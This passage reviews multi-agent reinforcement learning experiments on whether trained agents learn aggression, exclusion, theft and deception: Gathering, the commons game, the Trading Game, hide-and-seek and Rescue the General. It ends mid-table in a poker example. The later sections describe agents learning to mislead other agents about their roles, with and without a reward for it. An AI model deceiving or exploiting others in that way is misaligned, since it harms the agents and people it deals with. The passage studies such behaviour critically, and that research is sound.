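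Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, found much the same payoffs with a different learning method, actor-critic, which learns a policy directly and guides it with a separate estimate of future reward. They trained selfish agents on their own reward alone, and cooperative agents on their own reward plus half of their partner's. An agent earned more by cooperating less, however cooperative its partner was, but the pair earned more in total when both cooperated. The researchers also trained a network to recognise how cooperative an opponent was, and the main clue was how often the opponent fired.

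Rewarding agents only for collecting apples was enough to make them attack each other, even though they had no ancestors that had survived by attacking. That counts against the view that aggression has to come from natural selection, though the attacks may be only learned tactics. The less aggressive agents had always trained where apples were plentiful, so the experiment does not show whether scarcity creates a lasting habit of attacking. Researchers could test this by moving agents trained under scarcity into a world full of apples and measuring how long they keep firing.

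Scarcity does not always predict aggression either. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on language models were more aggressive with abundant food than in most other conditions, but these agents had already learned from human writing.

### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the learners while keeping the game the same. More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, fired more. An attack takes time now and brings apples later. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 78 per cent as much as one available at once, compared with only 7 per cent with a factor of 0.9. But where apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

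Storing more experience had the opposite effect. A deep Q-network learns from a store of recent events, in which new events replace old ones. Agents that stored a million events fired the beam less often than agents that stored 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the other agent helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it, so attacking brings less reward.

Agents with larger networks fired more often. Collecting apples hardly depends on what the other agent is doing, but hitting that agent requires tracking a moving target, which a small network may not have the capacity to learn.

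A second game, Wolfpack, gave the reverse result, so the first game doesn't show that more capable agents are more aggressive in general. In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that hunt a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. The bonus is meant to reflect that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. The game has no scavengers and represents their thefts only by giving a lone hunter a smaller reward.

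In Wolfpack, cooperation means hunting together, which Leibo and colleagues measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture. A bigger bonus and a larger capture distance both raised this number. Some wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before touching it. Wolves with larger networks hunted alone less often, because working with a partner is harder to learn than chasing prey alone and the extra capacity helped them learn it.

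Both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma, so a theorist who had only the four payoffs R, P, S and T would expect the same behaviour in each. Behaviour differs because the games differ in which policy is harder to carry out. On this evidence, a larger network makes agents better at complicated behaviour that earns reward, and whether that behaviour is hostile depends on the environment.

Wolfpack is weaker evidence that capability makes agents peaceful. A wolf that hunts alone fails to share a bonus, but it doesn't attack anybody and has no weapon. The game therefore didn't test whether larger networks would show restraint where aggression would have been rewarded. Capability also had mixed effects in Gathering, where patience and network size raised the rate of fire while a larger memory lowered it. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default.

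The explanation based on difficulty is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the results. If it is correct, small networks should fire about as often as large ones when the beam is much easier to aim. Researchers could test this by widening the beam.

### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

However greedily the agents eat in Gathering, every apple comes back on time. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, removed that guarantee. In their commons game, twelve agents share an orchard where the chance that an apple regrows depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it:

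| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowing at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |

When an agent takes the last apple in a patch, no more apples grow there until the game resets. That agent gets the full value of the apple, but all the agents lose the future apples. As before, agents can fire a beam, and a hit brings no reward or penalty, but one hit now removes another agent for 25 steps. Each agent learns independently with a deep Q-network.

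When Perolat and colleagues put one agent alone on a small map, it learned to leave enough apples for the patch to recover. A failure to learn about regrowth therefore does not fully explain the depletion in the larger game. A lone agent benefits later from the apples it leaves, but when an agent has eleven neighbours, they eat most of them.

With so many agents, one agent's reward does not reveal much about the group, so the study used four measures, including efficiency and sustainability. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. If agents harvest steadily in a game of 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500 when the apples last to the end and about 250 when the last apple is gone by step 500.

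Equality uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If R_i is the total reward of agent i, and N is the number of agents, then

equality = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N Σ_i R_i)

The numerator adds up the differences between every pair of agents. With twelve agents, equality is 1 if all collect the same amount, 0.5 if six share everything equally and the other six get nothing, and 1/12 if one agent takes everything.

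Peace is the average number of agents in play:

peace = (N × T − total steps that agents spend removed) / T

where T is the length of the game. If each of the twelve agents spends 100 of 1,000 steps out of the game, peace is 10.8. This measures successful hits, whereas the rate of fire in Gathering also counts misses. A group of agents that fired constantly but dodged well would score as perfectly peaceful.

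The group went through three phases in training. During roughly the first 900 games, the agents began by wandering at random and gradually learned to head for dense patches of apples. They soon learned not to fire because it brought them no benefit, so the group became more peaceful. The orchard stayed healthy because they were still poor at harvesting.

From about game 900 the agents were so good at collecting apples that they stripped the orchard before it could recover. By the middle of a game no apples were left and none could grow. At the lowest point the agents collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they acted at random.

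The recovery began around game 1,500. Once apples were very scarce, agents learned to hit a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. They later did this even when apples were less scarce, and peace fell steadily. Yet the total harvest and its sustainability rose until both slightly exceeded their original levels. The apples could regrow because some agents were out of the game at any moment, which left fewer to eat them.

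The agents stopped using the beam and took it up again only after their own overharvesting had created a shortage. A researcher who had ended training at game 900 would therefore have reported that these agents learn to live in peace. This is a practical example of the problem with short training runs that the theory of learning suggested. Scarcity also need not be a fixed setting that the experimenter chooses, since here the agents caused the shortage under a regrowth rule that the experimenter wrote.

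Perolat and colleagues tested whether the fighting caused the recovery by repeating the experiment without the beam, a method called ablation. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often used up the orchard before the end of the game. The beam therefore helped preserve the apples, but aggression may not have been essential. Removing agents at random for 25 steps at a time might have let the orchard recover just as well. If so, the benefit came from the rule that an agent temporarily cannot eat after being hit.

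### Holding a territory

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It learned to stay in a small part of the map and use the beam to keep the others out. Inside this territory it generally left enough apples for the stock to regrow, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map. The armed agent covered less ground than the others but collected more apples.

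The agent learns the same restraint as a lone agent, because leaving some apples uneaten increases its reward once nobody else can eat them. Perolat and colleagues compare this to a resource passing into private ownership, and point out that people have also divided fisheries into territories. The trained agent needed only a way to keep others out, not an idea of ownership.

But the experimenters gave the agent this way of keeping others out by arming it alone. When all twelve agents could fire, the map's layout made a large difference. Perolat and colleagues built maps with four walled regions and varied the number of entrances to each. With a single entrance, inequality rose, and the first agent to learn to exclude the others could take most of the rewards for a long time. With several entrances, or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

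They also followed whichever agent had done best in the first 1,000 games to see whether it stayed ahead. Its lead eventually disappeared when the four regions were equally productive, but the other agents never caught up when one region had denser apples, which therefore regrew faster. An equality score from a single stage of training would not show whether an advantage was temporary or lasting.

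Exclusion was therefore easiest to learn where an agent had a better weapon or a defensible place. Neither is specific to animals, and many worlds could contain something similar, so exclusion is more plausible as a generic trait than if it depended on one particular map. But in all these worlds, agents can drive others away only with a beam, and an agent loses only time by using it.

Perolat and colleagues also compared groups with different numbers of armed agents, which could fire, and unarmed agents, which could not. Late in training, armed agents did better than unarmed ones, however many there were of each. The equilibrium was for all twelve to be armed, but the average reward was highest with five armed agents and seven unarmed ones. Some conflict was better for the group than none, but individual incentives led to much more than the best amount. Once more than five agents were unarmed,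 disarming one more helped the remaining armed agents and hurt the unarmed ones.

### Repeats with other algorithms

More recent experiments have reproduced the overharvesting more clearly than the recovery. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the commons game to run much faster and trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly but limits the size of each update. The three maps were an open one, one with two rooms that had a single entrance each, and one with two rooms that had two entrances each, so that two agents had to guard a room together.

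On every map, agents that learned from their own reward did badly:

| Map | Mean return, own reward | Mean return, shared reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| One entrance per room | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Two entrances per room | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

The orchard did not recover as it had in 2017, even though the agents had a beam that could send others away and two of the maps had rooms they could defend. Walls did slow the damage. On the open map, a single selfish agent among cooperative ones could do severe harm, because it took the last apples in each patch. When each room had one entrance, severe harm required more than one selfish agent, since an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

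Several differences could explain why fighting did not restore the harvest. Apples regrow more slowly in this version. Even with three or more apples nearby, an apple has a 2.5 per cent chance of regrowing at each step, so it takes 40 steps on average, compared with 10 in the richest patches of the original. The agents in the main training curves also share one network, which speeds up training but pushes them towards the same conventions and may make it harder for one to become a guard while the others stay away. Guo and colleagues measured restraint by the number of apples left, which can show that agents overharvested but not how much they fought.

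The rules for the beam may also matter. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), an agent loses 1 unit of reward for firing and 50 for being hit. This penalty does not by itself stop anyone from eating, so fighting may not give the orchard time to regrow in the way that removing agents did in the 2017 study. Agents that learned only from their own reward collected less in total, and shared it less equally, than agents that also valued fairness and the rewards of others.

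A small detail of timing can change a result that looks general. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version of Gathering in which two agents could remove each other in the same step. Pairs of agents repeatedly removed each other, and neither could collect any apples. The experimenters treated this as an error and changed the rule. In Leibo and colleagues' game, by contrast, two aggressive agents took turns and both got some apples.

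*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original commons game. It kept the twelve agents and the 25-step removal, and gave no reward for hitting, but used a policy gradient method and shorter games of 250 steps. Across 20 training runs, the most sustainable harvests came from agents that adjusted one another's rewards rather than from agents that learned only from their own. Researchers also continue to study Gathering using programs written by language models, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026).

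The overharvesting therefore appears with more than one learning algorithm and regrowth rule, so it is unlikely to be specific to deep Q-networks. The evidence that conflict can restore a shared resource still comes mainly from the 2017 experiments. These studies are also not fully independent, because Leibo worked on Gathering, the original commons game and SocialJax, and the other groups mostly used modified versions of those environments.

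### Why this is not yet theft

Apples in these games belong to nobody until an agent picks them, and they then turn into reward that no other agent can take, so an agent that shoots a rival and eats the apples has not stolen them. An agent that does this in Gathering is more like a bird that drives a rival away from a fishing ground before the rival has caught anything than like a frigatebird that takes a fish a booby has already caught.

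Attack and exclusion also differ. In an open orchard, an agent can hit a rival wherever they meet, and both may keep moving over the same ground. Exclusion means keeping others out of a particular place, as the single armed agent did. Neither is the same as a dominance hierarchy, in which some agents regularly yield to others. Two aggressive agents in Gathering take turns removing each other, so neither regularly yields, and an equality score does not measure who yields to whom.

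The armed agent's territory comes closest to a setting for theft. The apples there keep regrowing because the agent has left some uneaten, so an intruder that eats them benefits from the agent's restraint and gives nothing back. But the agent has neither picked nor planted those apples, and its restraint is hard to count as production. Theft in the strict sense requires a world where an agent can gather or make something and keep it where another agent can take it.

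## Taking goods that another agent has gathered

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) built a world called the Trading Game. Theft is possible there because agents carry what they gather, eat it slowly, and can put it on the ground, where any other agent can pick it up.

### The Trading Game

Each morning, two patches of fruit appear in the left-hand corners of a grid and two patches of greens in the right-hand corners. Each patch holds five units of food. Four agents learn independently by proximal policy optimisation. An agent can move in four directions, do nothing, pick up all the fruit or all the greens on its square, or put down half a unit of either food. None of these nine actions is specifically for stealing, fighting or punishing.

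At every step an agent automatically eats a tenth of a unit of whatever it carries. It gets a reward of 0.1 if it has only one kind of food and 1 if it has both. It also earns 1 for each unit of fresh food it gathers. It earns nothing for picking up food that another agent has put down, so a thief is rewarded only for eating what it takes. Without this rule, two agents could earn endless reward by passing the same fruit back and forth.

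Days and nights last 24 steps each. At night, an agent loses up to 10 points per step unless it stays close to a campfire in the middle of the grid. An agent has enough time during the day to empty one patch but not to visit both kinds. Agents therefore tend to reach the fire with plenty of one food and none of the other, and have nothing to do there until morning.

Swapping half a unit gives an agent five steps on which it eats both foods. Its reward on each of those steps rises from 0.1 to 1, a total gain of 4.5, but it runs out of its own food five steps sooner, which lowers its reward by at most 0.5. A swap is therefore worth about 4 to each side. An agent that takes the other's half unit and gives nothing gains the full 4.5, and its victim loses 0.5. With T = 4.5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −0.5, a single swap is a mild prisoner's dilemma. Cheating brings only half a point more than trading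 and puts later swaps worth 4 points each at risk.

By about 10,000 training iterations, the agents had learned to gather by day and sit by the fire at night, but they kept their food to themselves for another 45,000. Trade began with half a unit over three nights. Thousands of iterations later, it settled at about nine fruits and nine greens, which is close to the practical maximum. Reaching that point took up to four days of computing.

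### How the agents protected their food

In four of the five original runs, the agents formed two pairs, and every pair used the same routine. The partners stand on neighbouring squares and each puts down half a unit of food. They change places, pick up what the other left, and go back to start again. Meeting on one square would be simpler, but then either agent could grab the other's food at once. Using separate squares gives an agent time to take its food back if its partner offers nothing.

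Garbus and Pollack tested this defence by taking control of one agent and making it cheat. Sometimes it took back its own food after its partner had put some down, and sometimes it went for the partner's food without offering any. They tried both tricks with every agent in the four runs, and the partner saved its food each time. This defence is surprisingly thorough, given that the partner stood to lose only half a point. Garbus and Pollack suspect that an agent benefits from refusing to be cheated mainly because this gives the other agent a reason to make an offer.

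Agents were much worse at protecting food from outsiders. Garbus and Pollack steered an agent into the other pair's trades and used it to take food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the intruder. Others would not start a swap with an outsider beside them, or stopped trading for good after one loss. The same pair might guard against one outsider and ignore another, so these agents had learned to deal with particular individuals and had no general rule about strangers near food. Trading also depended on who the partner was. When Garbus and Pollack kept the usual partners away from the fire, many of the remaining agents would not trade with each other.

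The seven robberies show that the agents were easy to rob, but a person chose the thief's moves. The agents themselves had learned to trade and to guard against their partners. This guarding suggests that agents sometimes took each other's food during training, since they would otherwise have had little to guard against, but Garbus and Pollack don't report how often this happened. They suggest that outsiders may not have learned to rob well because, if both pairs discover trade at about the same time, an agent soon earns more by trading with its partner than by raiding the other pair.

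### Buying off a disruptive agent

In the fifth run the agents spread out unevenly. Purple gathered from both a fruit patch and a greens patch, accepting a small penalty at dusk, and so had less reason to trade. Pink had the other greens patch to itself, while Blue and Orange shared the remaining fruit patch. Two agents therefore had fruit to offer, but only Pink was likely to want it.

Pink puts down some greens at the fire and moves towards Blue. Orange moves away from Blue to collect the greens, and Pink and Blue then trade undisturbed. The fully trained agents did this in every test game.

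To find out whether the greens mattered, Garbus and Pollack took control of Pink and withheld them from Orange. Orange then stood on a square that Pink and Blue might have used for their swap. When Blue put down a fruit for Pink, Orange stepped onto the fruit's square, where it could take the fruit before Pink arrived. Garbus and Pollack also had to control Pink during the attempted trade, because Pink would not try to trade with Blue until it had left something for Orange.

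Pink could have learned to do this without planning it. Agents with surplus food sometimes drop it without getting anything in return, and Purple did so in the same game for no apparent reason. If Pink once dropped some greens by chance and Orange went to collect them, Pink's next trade with Blue would have gone through, and the reward would have made Pink more likely to drop greens again. Pink also gives up little, since half a unit of greens is worth at most half a point to it, while an undisturbed swap with Blue brings about 4.

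Orange's role is harder to interpret. It may have learned to block trades when Pink doesn't pay, or it may just have stayed near two agents that were handling food. Orange stood on the likely exchange square before there was any food on it, which fits blocking better. But Garbus and Pollack describe only one six-step sequence and do not report how often Orange interfered with and without payment. Repeating the test over many games would be an easy improvement.

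Researchers have compared this behaviour to tolerated theft, an anthropological term for sharing in which an owner lets others take food because it isn't worth defending. *A marginal model of tolerated theft* (1996) analyses this through the value of each additional portion, which is low for an owner with plenty and high for a hungry rival. The model predicts that tolerated theft is most likely in small groups and with medium-sized packets of food.

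Pink and Orange fit the general idea, since half a unit of greens is worth up to nine times as much to Orange as to Pink. But agents in this game cannot fight, so Pink does not give up the greens to avoid a fight. Captive Asian small-clawed otters may be a closer animal parallel. In *Effects of food type and abundance on begging and sharing*, otters with food shared it with relatives whose begging kept them from eating in peace.

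Under the strict definition of theft, the payment is a borderline case. Orange eats greens that Pink gathered and gives Pink no food in return, but Pink puts the greens down before Orange takes them. Blue's fruit would be a clearer case, because Blue had put it down for Pink.

### Four runs out of fifteen

Garbus and Pollack also trained agents in worlds where each patch of one food held six units and each patch of the other held four. Tolerated theft appeared in one of five runs with one arrangement and in two of five with the other. Including the original five runs, it appeared in 4 out of 15, or 27 per cent.

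With only 15 runs, the underlying rate could be very different from the observed one, and the 95 per cent interval goes from about 8 to 55 per cent. Four or more cases would be very unlikely if the true rate were 8 per cent, and four or fewer would be just as unlikely if it were 55 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the true rate was the same in all 15 runs, although the food supply differed between them.

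So tolerated theft arose in more than one run, which matters because researchers tend to highlight striking runs. But the evidence does not show that agents in this world usually develop it, let alone that optimisers in general do. All 15 runs also used the same learning algorithm and nearly the same rules.

The low rate may underestimate how often the behaviour develops when an agent has no partner. In the fifth of the original runs, it developed after two agents ended up sharing a fruit patch. In the other four, each agent found its own patch, so every agent had a partner and none was left over to disrupt a trade. The 27 per cent may therefore mostly measure how often agents divide the food unevenly. Researchers could assign the patches so that two agents always have to share one, then count how often the agent without a partner learns to interfere and is rewarded for it. If this happened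 nearly every time, tolerated theft would be a much better candidate for a generic trait.

The count leaves out ten runs with weaker night penalties, in which trade hardly developed. When Garbus and Pollack cut the maximum penalty from 10 points per step to 3, agents stayed out after dark to gather both foods for themselves. They never learned the higher-earning behavior of agents under the heavy penalty, and they traded less and earned less in total. They even lost more points to the darkness, because they spent so much longer in it.

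With no penalty, agents had no reason to gather at the fire. They passed each other slightly more food than with the 3-point penalty, but mostly by dropping surplus they would never have eaten, and they seldom got anything back. Regular trade did not emerge within ten days of computing.

Removing the night penalty is not a fair test of whether tolerated theft is generic, because it changes the problem the agents face. The penalty stops agents from gathering both foods and keeps them with the same neighbours for long periods. Tolerated theft could still be a design artefact, since it depends on a number that the experimenters chose. Garbus and Pollack point out that other conditions could also discourage agents from gathering both foods, such as difficult ground between the patches or differences in what each agent is good at gathering. Tolerated theft would look less like an artefact if it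 appeared under those conditions too.

### Why there has to be something to steal

Before the Trading Game, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues built a larger world called Fruit Market, described in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its apple farmers harvest apples easily but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true of its banana farmers. An agent can announce an offer, such as one apple for one banana. When two nearby agents make compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit in a single step. This rule makes theft impossible because neither agent has to hand over its fruit first.

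Johanson and colleagues also tried replacing the offers with simpler actions. In one version agents could drop a fruit on the ground, and in another they could give one to the nearest agent. They thought theft was likely, since an agent could take a fruit and give nothing back. Theft never arose, because after brief early exploration the agents almost entirely stopped dropping or giving fruit. An agent that has just dropped an apple does best to pick it up and eat it, at least in the short term. For a trade to happen, another agent must drop the other fruit nearby at about the same time, and both must leave the fruit they dropped alone.

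This result does not show that the agents were honest, since they had no opportunity to steal. Suppose that another agent's food lies within reach for a fraction e of the time, that taking it brings a reward v, and that watching for it costs c in lost gathering. Watching for food to steal is worthwhile only if

e × v > c

In the Trading Game, v is 4.5 for half a unit of the missing food. If c is 0.1, e has to be above about 2 per cent. In Fruit Market without the offers, e was practically zero.

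Theft also tends to lower e, because an agent that loses the food it puts down learns to stop putting it down. Theft can last only if its victims have another reason to keep exposing their goods. In the Trading Game, that reason is the 4 points from each successful swap. A booby has to keep fishing whether or not a frigatebird is waiting to rob it, and a web-building spider likewise has to keep catching prey.

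Agents may have to learn even to keep a stock of food. In the usual version of Fruit Market, an agent that has not eaten for 30 steps loses a point at every further step. When Johanson and colleagues removed this penalty, agents ate their fruit almost as soon as they picked it, carried less than one item of each kind on average, and hardly traded. Without the penalty, they still learned to trade, though more slowly, if each could harvest only the fruit it was good at. The Trading Game avoids this difficulty by making agents eat at a fixed, slow rate, so they always have food left when they reach the fire. These leftovers may have helped trade develop there as much as the campfire did.

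Whether agents learned to trade also depended on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with A2C, an older algorithm, never learned to trade in the final version of Fruit Market, even with the ready-made offers, and half of the 16 never did better than an agent that stood still and never ate. Such agents will therefore not show any theft that depends on trade, however much reward it might have earned them.

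### Worlds with a ready-made way to take

An experimenter can avoid these difficulties by building theft into the rules. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) introduces the Civilization Game, in which agents claim squares on a grid and earn a point per turn for each square they hold. An agent that moves onto another agent's square gets a bonus of 10 points, and the owner loses 25.

Four agents using Q-learning kept invading one another. This is weak evidence that they had learned to take, because the bonus already rewards taking and Long found that they scored hardly better than agents moving at random, which also invade each other constantly. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) goes further by giving agents built on language models an action called "Rob".

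Even when agents have a ready-made action for taking, using it may not be theft. Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, studied people and simple learning programs in an economy where each could freely take the others' goods. In five of six sessions, the people invented "mutual taking", in which each side let the other take goods, turning theft into a form of trade. The programs did not invent this convention but adopted it once Kimbrough made it available. Counting "take" actions would therefore overstate theft unless one also checks whether the other side takes something back.

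### Eating crops that others have tended

Farming exposes goods to theft even without trade, because a crop must stand in the open until it is ripe. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world with a nutritious but rare plant, a useless weed that crowds it out, and a poor wild food that grows by itself. Agents can carry water and seeds and harvest any plant, including the weed. Each agent learns independently from its own reward.

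Groups of four agents learned to farm when wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future reward. They cleared weeds in summer and spread seeds and water in winter. With more than about five agents, farming failed and the agents lived on wild food. If agents kept their positions from one game to the next, the limit rose to about ten. Hamon and colleagues attributed the failure to "cheaters" that ate crops without doing any of the work.

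If they are right, this is closer to theft than anything in the orchard experiments, because the farmers had watered and weeded the crops that others ate. The agents also had no special action for stealing, so they would have used the ordinary harvest action. But the evidence for cheaters is indirect. Hamon and colleagues measured how common the crop was and how much the hardest-working agent watered and weeded, and both were low in large groups. A larger group may have eaten the plants before they could spread enough seed, as in the commons game, even if all the agents had shared the work equally. Recording which agent tended each plant and which one harvested it would settle the question.

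In another version, Hamon and colleagues let agents that earned enough reward copy themselves and removed those that earned too little. Cheaters could multiply on the same terms as farmers, yet farming survived as the population grew towards the limit of 32. Hamon and colleagues describe the copying as a simple form of social learning, but it is also a form of natural selection, since successful policies multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. Adding selection brought farming back in this experiment, though it should have made cheating worse if exploitation were a product of natural selection.

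## Hiding, bluffing and misleading

Deception, unlike theft, works only if another agent acts on a false belief or prediction. Researchers have reported deception in trained agents several times, though some of them rewarded the agents for it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, distinguishes deception that training explicitly rewards from deception that arises without such an incentive. Concealment is stronger evidence about optimisers in general when the experimenter rewarded it less, so this section starts with the weakest case, a game where concealment is the whole objective.

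### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. At each step the hiders get 1 if the seekers can see none of them and −1 if the seekers can see any. The seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. Agents can move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place, but they are not directly rewarded for handling objects. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

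The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, playing against copies of themselves, and went through six stages:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
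| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the forts | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | No count given |

The counts are rough. Baker and colleagues also give a figure of 132.3 million games for their default model to reach stage 4.

In stage 4 the hiders had no use for the ramps and gained only by keeping them from the seekers, much as an agent in Gathering gained by keeping its rival away from the apples. They did this even in a simpler world where agents could lock only boxes, by pulling the ramp into their room and then blocking the doors. If denying rivals their tools is a generic trait, we would expect agents to find another way to do it when one method is unavailable. However, the hiders always had a head start, and the seekers might otherwise have reached the ramps first.

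Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last. But their simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so a seeker could climb from a locked ramp onto a box, hold on to it and "surf" across the floor to the fort. Surfing was an unintended artefact of the simulation's design.

In another version, the seekers earned reward by collecting food and the hiders lost the same amount. Here the hiders exploited their head start even more directly, pushing the immobile seekers into a corner and walling them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

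The six stages come from three training runs, and they needed a lot of computing. The default setup used 64,000 short stretches of play for each update of the policy. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more experience to reach stage 4, but with 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. The agents also needed a second network, used only in training, which estimated future reward from information about the whole world. When this network received only what the agents saw, they never got past stage 3 with the same amount of computing.

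The variety of the environment also affected how many stages appeared. With randomly placed walls, all six appeared even when each team had one agent. Without walls, four appeared when team sizes varied, and only two when each team had one agent. In some of these simpler environments, hiders just ran away and held boxes as shields. A laboratory with fewer computers or a simpler environment would not have seen the teams compete over ramps.

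Whether any of this is deception depends on the definition. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the social deduction game Among Us, counts hiding information as deception. The stricter definition requires a false belief, and a wall that blocks a seeker's view does not create one. From stage 3 onwards the seekers climb into the forts, so they act as though they know where the hiders are. Because hiders are rewarded for staying out of sight, the game is not evidence that agents would hide without that reward.

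### Rescue the General

In hide-and-seek, all the agents know who is on which team. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, made a game called Rescue the General, where most agents have to infer this from behaviour. The main version has four blue agents, one red and one green. The blue agents know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. Red must find the general and kill him. Green gets a point for each tree it harvests and has no stake in what happens to the general. Agents can only move and shoot. Red can see the team of anyone in view, but the others cannot.

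Aitchison and colleagues did eight training runs. In four, red received a bonus for misleading others about its role, and this bonus made up roughly a quarter of its reward. In the other four, nobody received a bonus. In all eight, the researchers recorded how much bonus each agent earned or would have earned, so they could measure deception even in agents that gained nothing directly from it.

The bonus uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For each action, let

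ρ = (probability that an agent with the true role would act this way) / (probability that the observer gave to this action before seeing it)

Each action multiplies the observer's belief in the agent's true role by ρ, and the bonus is −log ρ. Suppose a blue agent thinks a stranger is red with probability 0.2 and green with probability 0.8. A red agent would shoot half the time here, and a green agent a tenth of the time, so the observer expects a shot with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the stranger is red and shoots, ρ is 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8. The observer's belief that it is red rises to 56 per cent, and the bonus is about −1. A red agent would walk to a tree with probability 0.1, and a green agent with probability 0.4. If the red stranger does this instead of shooting, ρ is 0.1/0.34, or about 0.29. The belief that it is red falls to 6 per cent, and the bonus is about 1.2.

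An agent cannot read other agents' beliefs, so a network estimates what they would infer from each action. The network learns from the other agents' actual predictions during training, and the researchers discard it afterwards.

The blue agents gave an average probability of 0.707 to each player's true role when red received no bonus, and 0.617 when red received a bonus for deceiving. Blue would have scored 0.659 by counting how many players each team has, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that rewarding deception left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the uncertainty is large, as the 95 per cent intervals for the two averages overlap and both include 0.659.

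Deception helped red only a little. Its average score, on a scale from −10 to 10, was −8.71 without the bonus and −7.21 with it, and the difference appeared only at the end of training. If no game had run out of time, these scores would mean that red won about 6 per cent of games without the bonus and 14 per cent with it. Blue took longer to learn to win against deceptive opponents but eventually did equally well.

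The red agents that received no reward for deception had the most to gain from it, yet they did not learn it. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful to red than they expected or too hard to learn. The agents rewarded for deception scored higher, which favours the second explanation because it suggests that the unrewarded agents would also have gained if they had found the same policy. *Deception and Communication* infers from earlier experiments that deception emerges from optimisation when agents see only part of their world and receive social rewards. Rescue the General has both features, but red did not learn to deceive without the added reward.

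Blue learned to act honestly whether or not its opponents were deceptive. This makes sense because blue agents have to recognise each other before they can move the general together. The task's rewards led to honesty as well as deception.

### The neutral agent

Unexpectedly, the green agents began by acting honestly but grew more deceptive during training, although they received no reward for deceiving. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to green agents, so green had to avoid looking green to survive.

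Green would then be deceiving without having a conflict of interest with any other agent. But this explanation depends on red imitating green, and red learned to deceive only when it received the bonus. If this explanation is right, green's behaviour was an indirect result of red's bonus. The evidence for a generic trait would be stronger if green had changed just as much in the four runs without a bonus.

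The deception score also doesn't measure whether the deceiver benefits. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1988 definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. Under that definition or the stricter one used here, green deceives only if it gains from misleading others. The score estimates only how an action would change another agent's belief. It does not record whether blue then held its fire or whether green harvested more trees as a result.

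A high score also need not mean that an agent has misled anyone. If observers know what an agent has seen and how each role behaves, the agent's average bonus cannot be above zero while it follows its role's usual policy, because the average is then minus the relative entropy, which is never negative. To mislead others on average, the agent therefore needs them to be wrong about what it has seen or how its role behaves. They can easily be wrong when nobody can see further than six squares, but a network that misjudges what others believe could also produce a high score.

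Green's result is therefore a promising sign of deception, but it does not meet the definition. A stronger test would be to make green behave in its typical way in some games and measure how much more often blue shot it in those games.

### Why poker players have to bluff

Poker rewards winning chips, with no bonus for misleading anyone. But a player who never bluffs will win less than one who sometimes does, as a very small version of the game shows.

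Two players, A and B, compete for a pot of 2 chips. A draws a card that is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only A can see it. A may bet 2 chips or check, which means betting nothing. If A checks, they turn over the card to decide who takes the pot. If A bets, B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call by putting in 2 chips too, in which case the card decides. A always bets with the winning card. The question is how often to bet with the losing one:

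| How often A bluffs with the losing card | B's best reply | A's average gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
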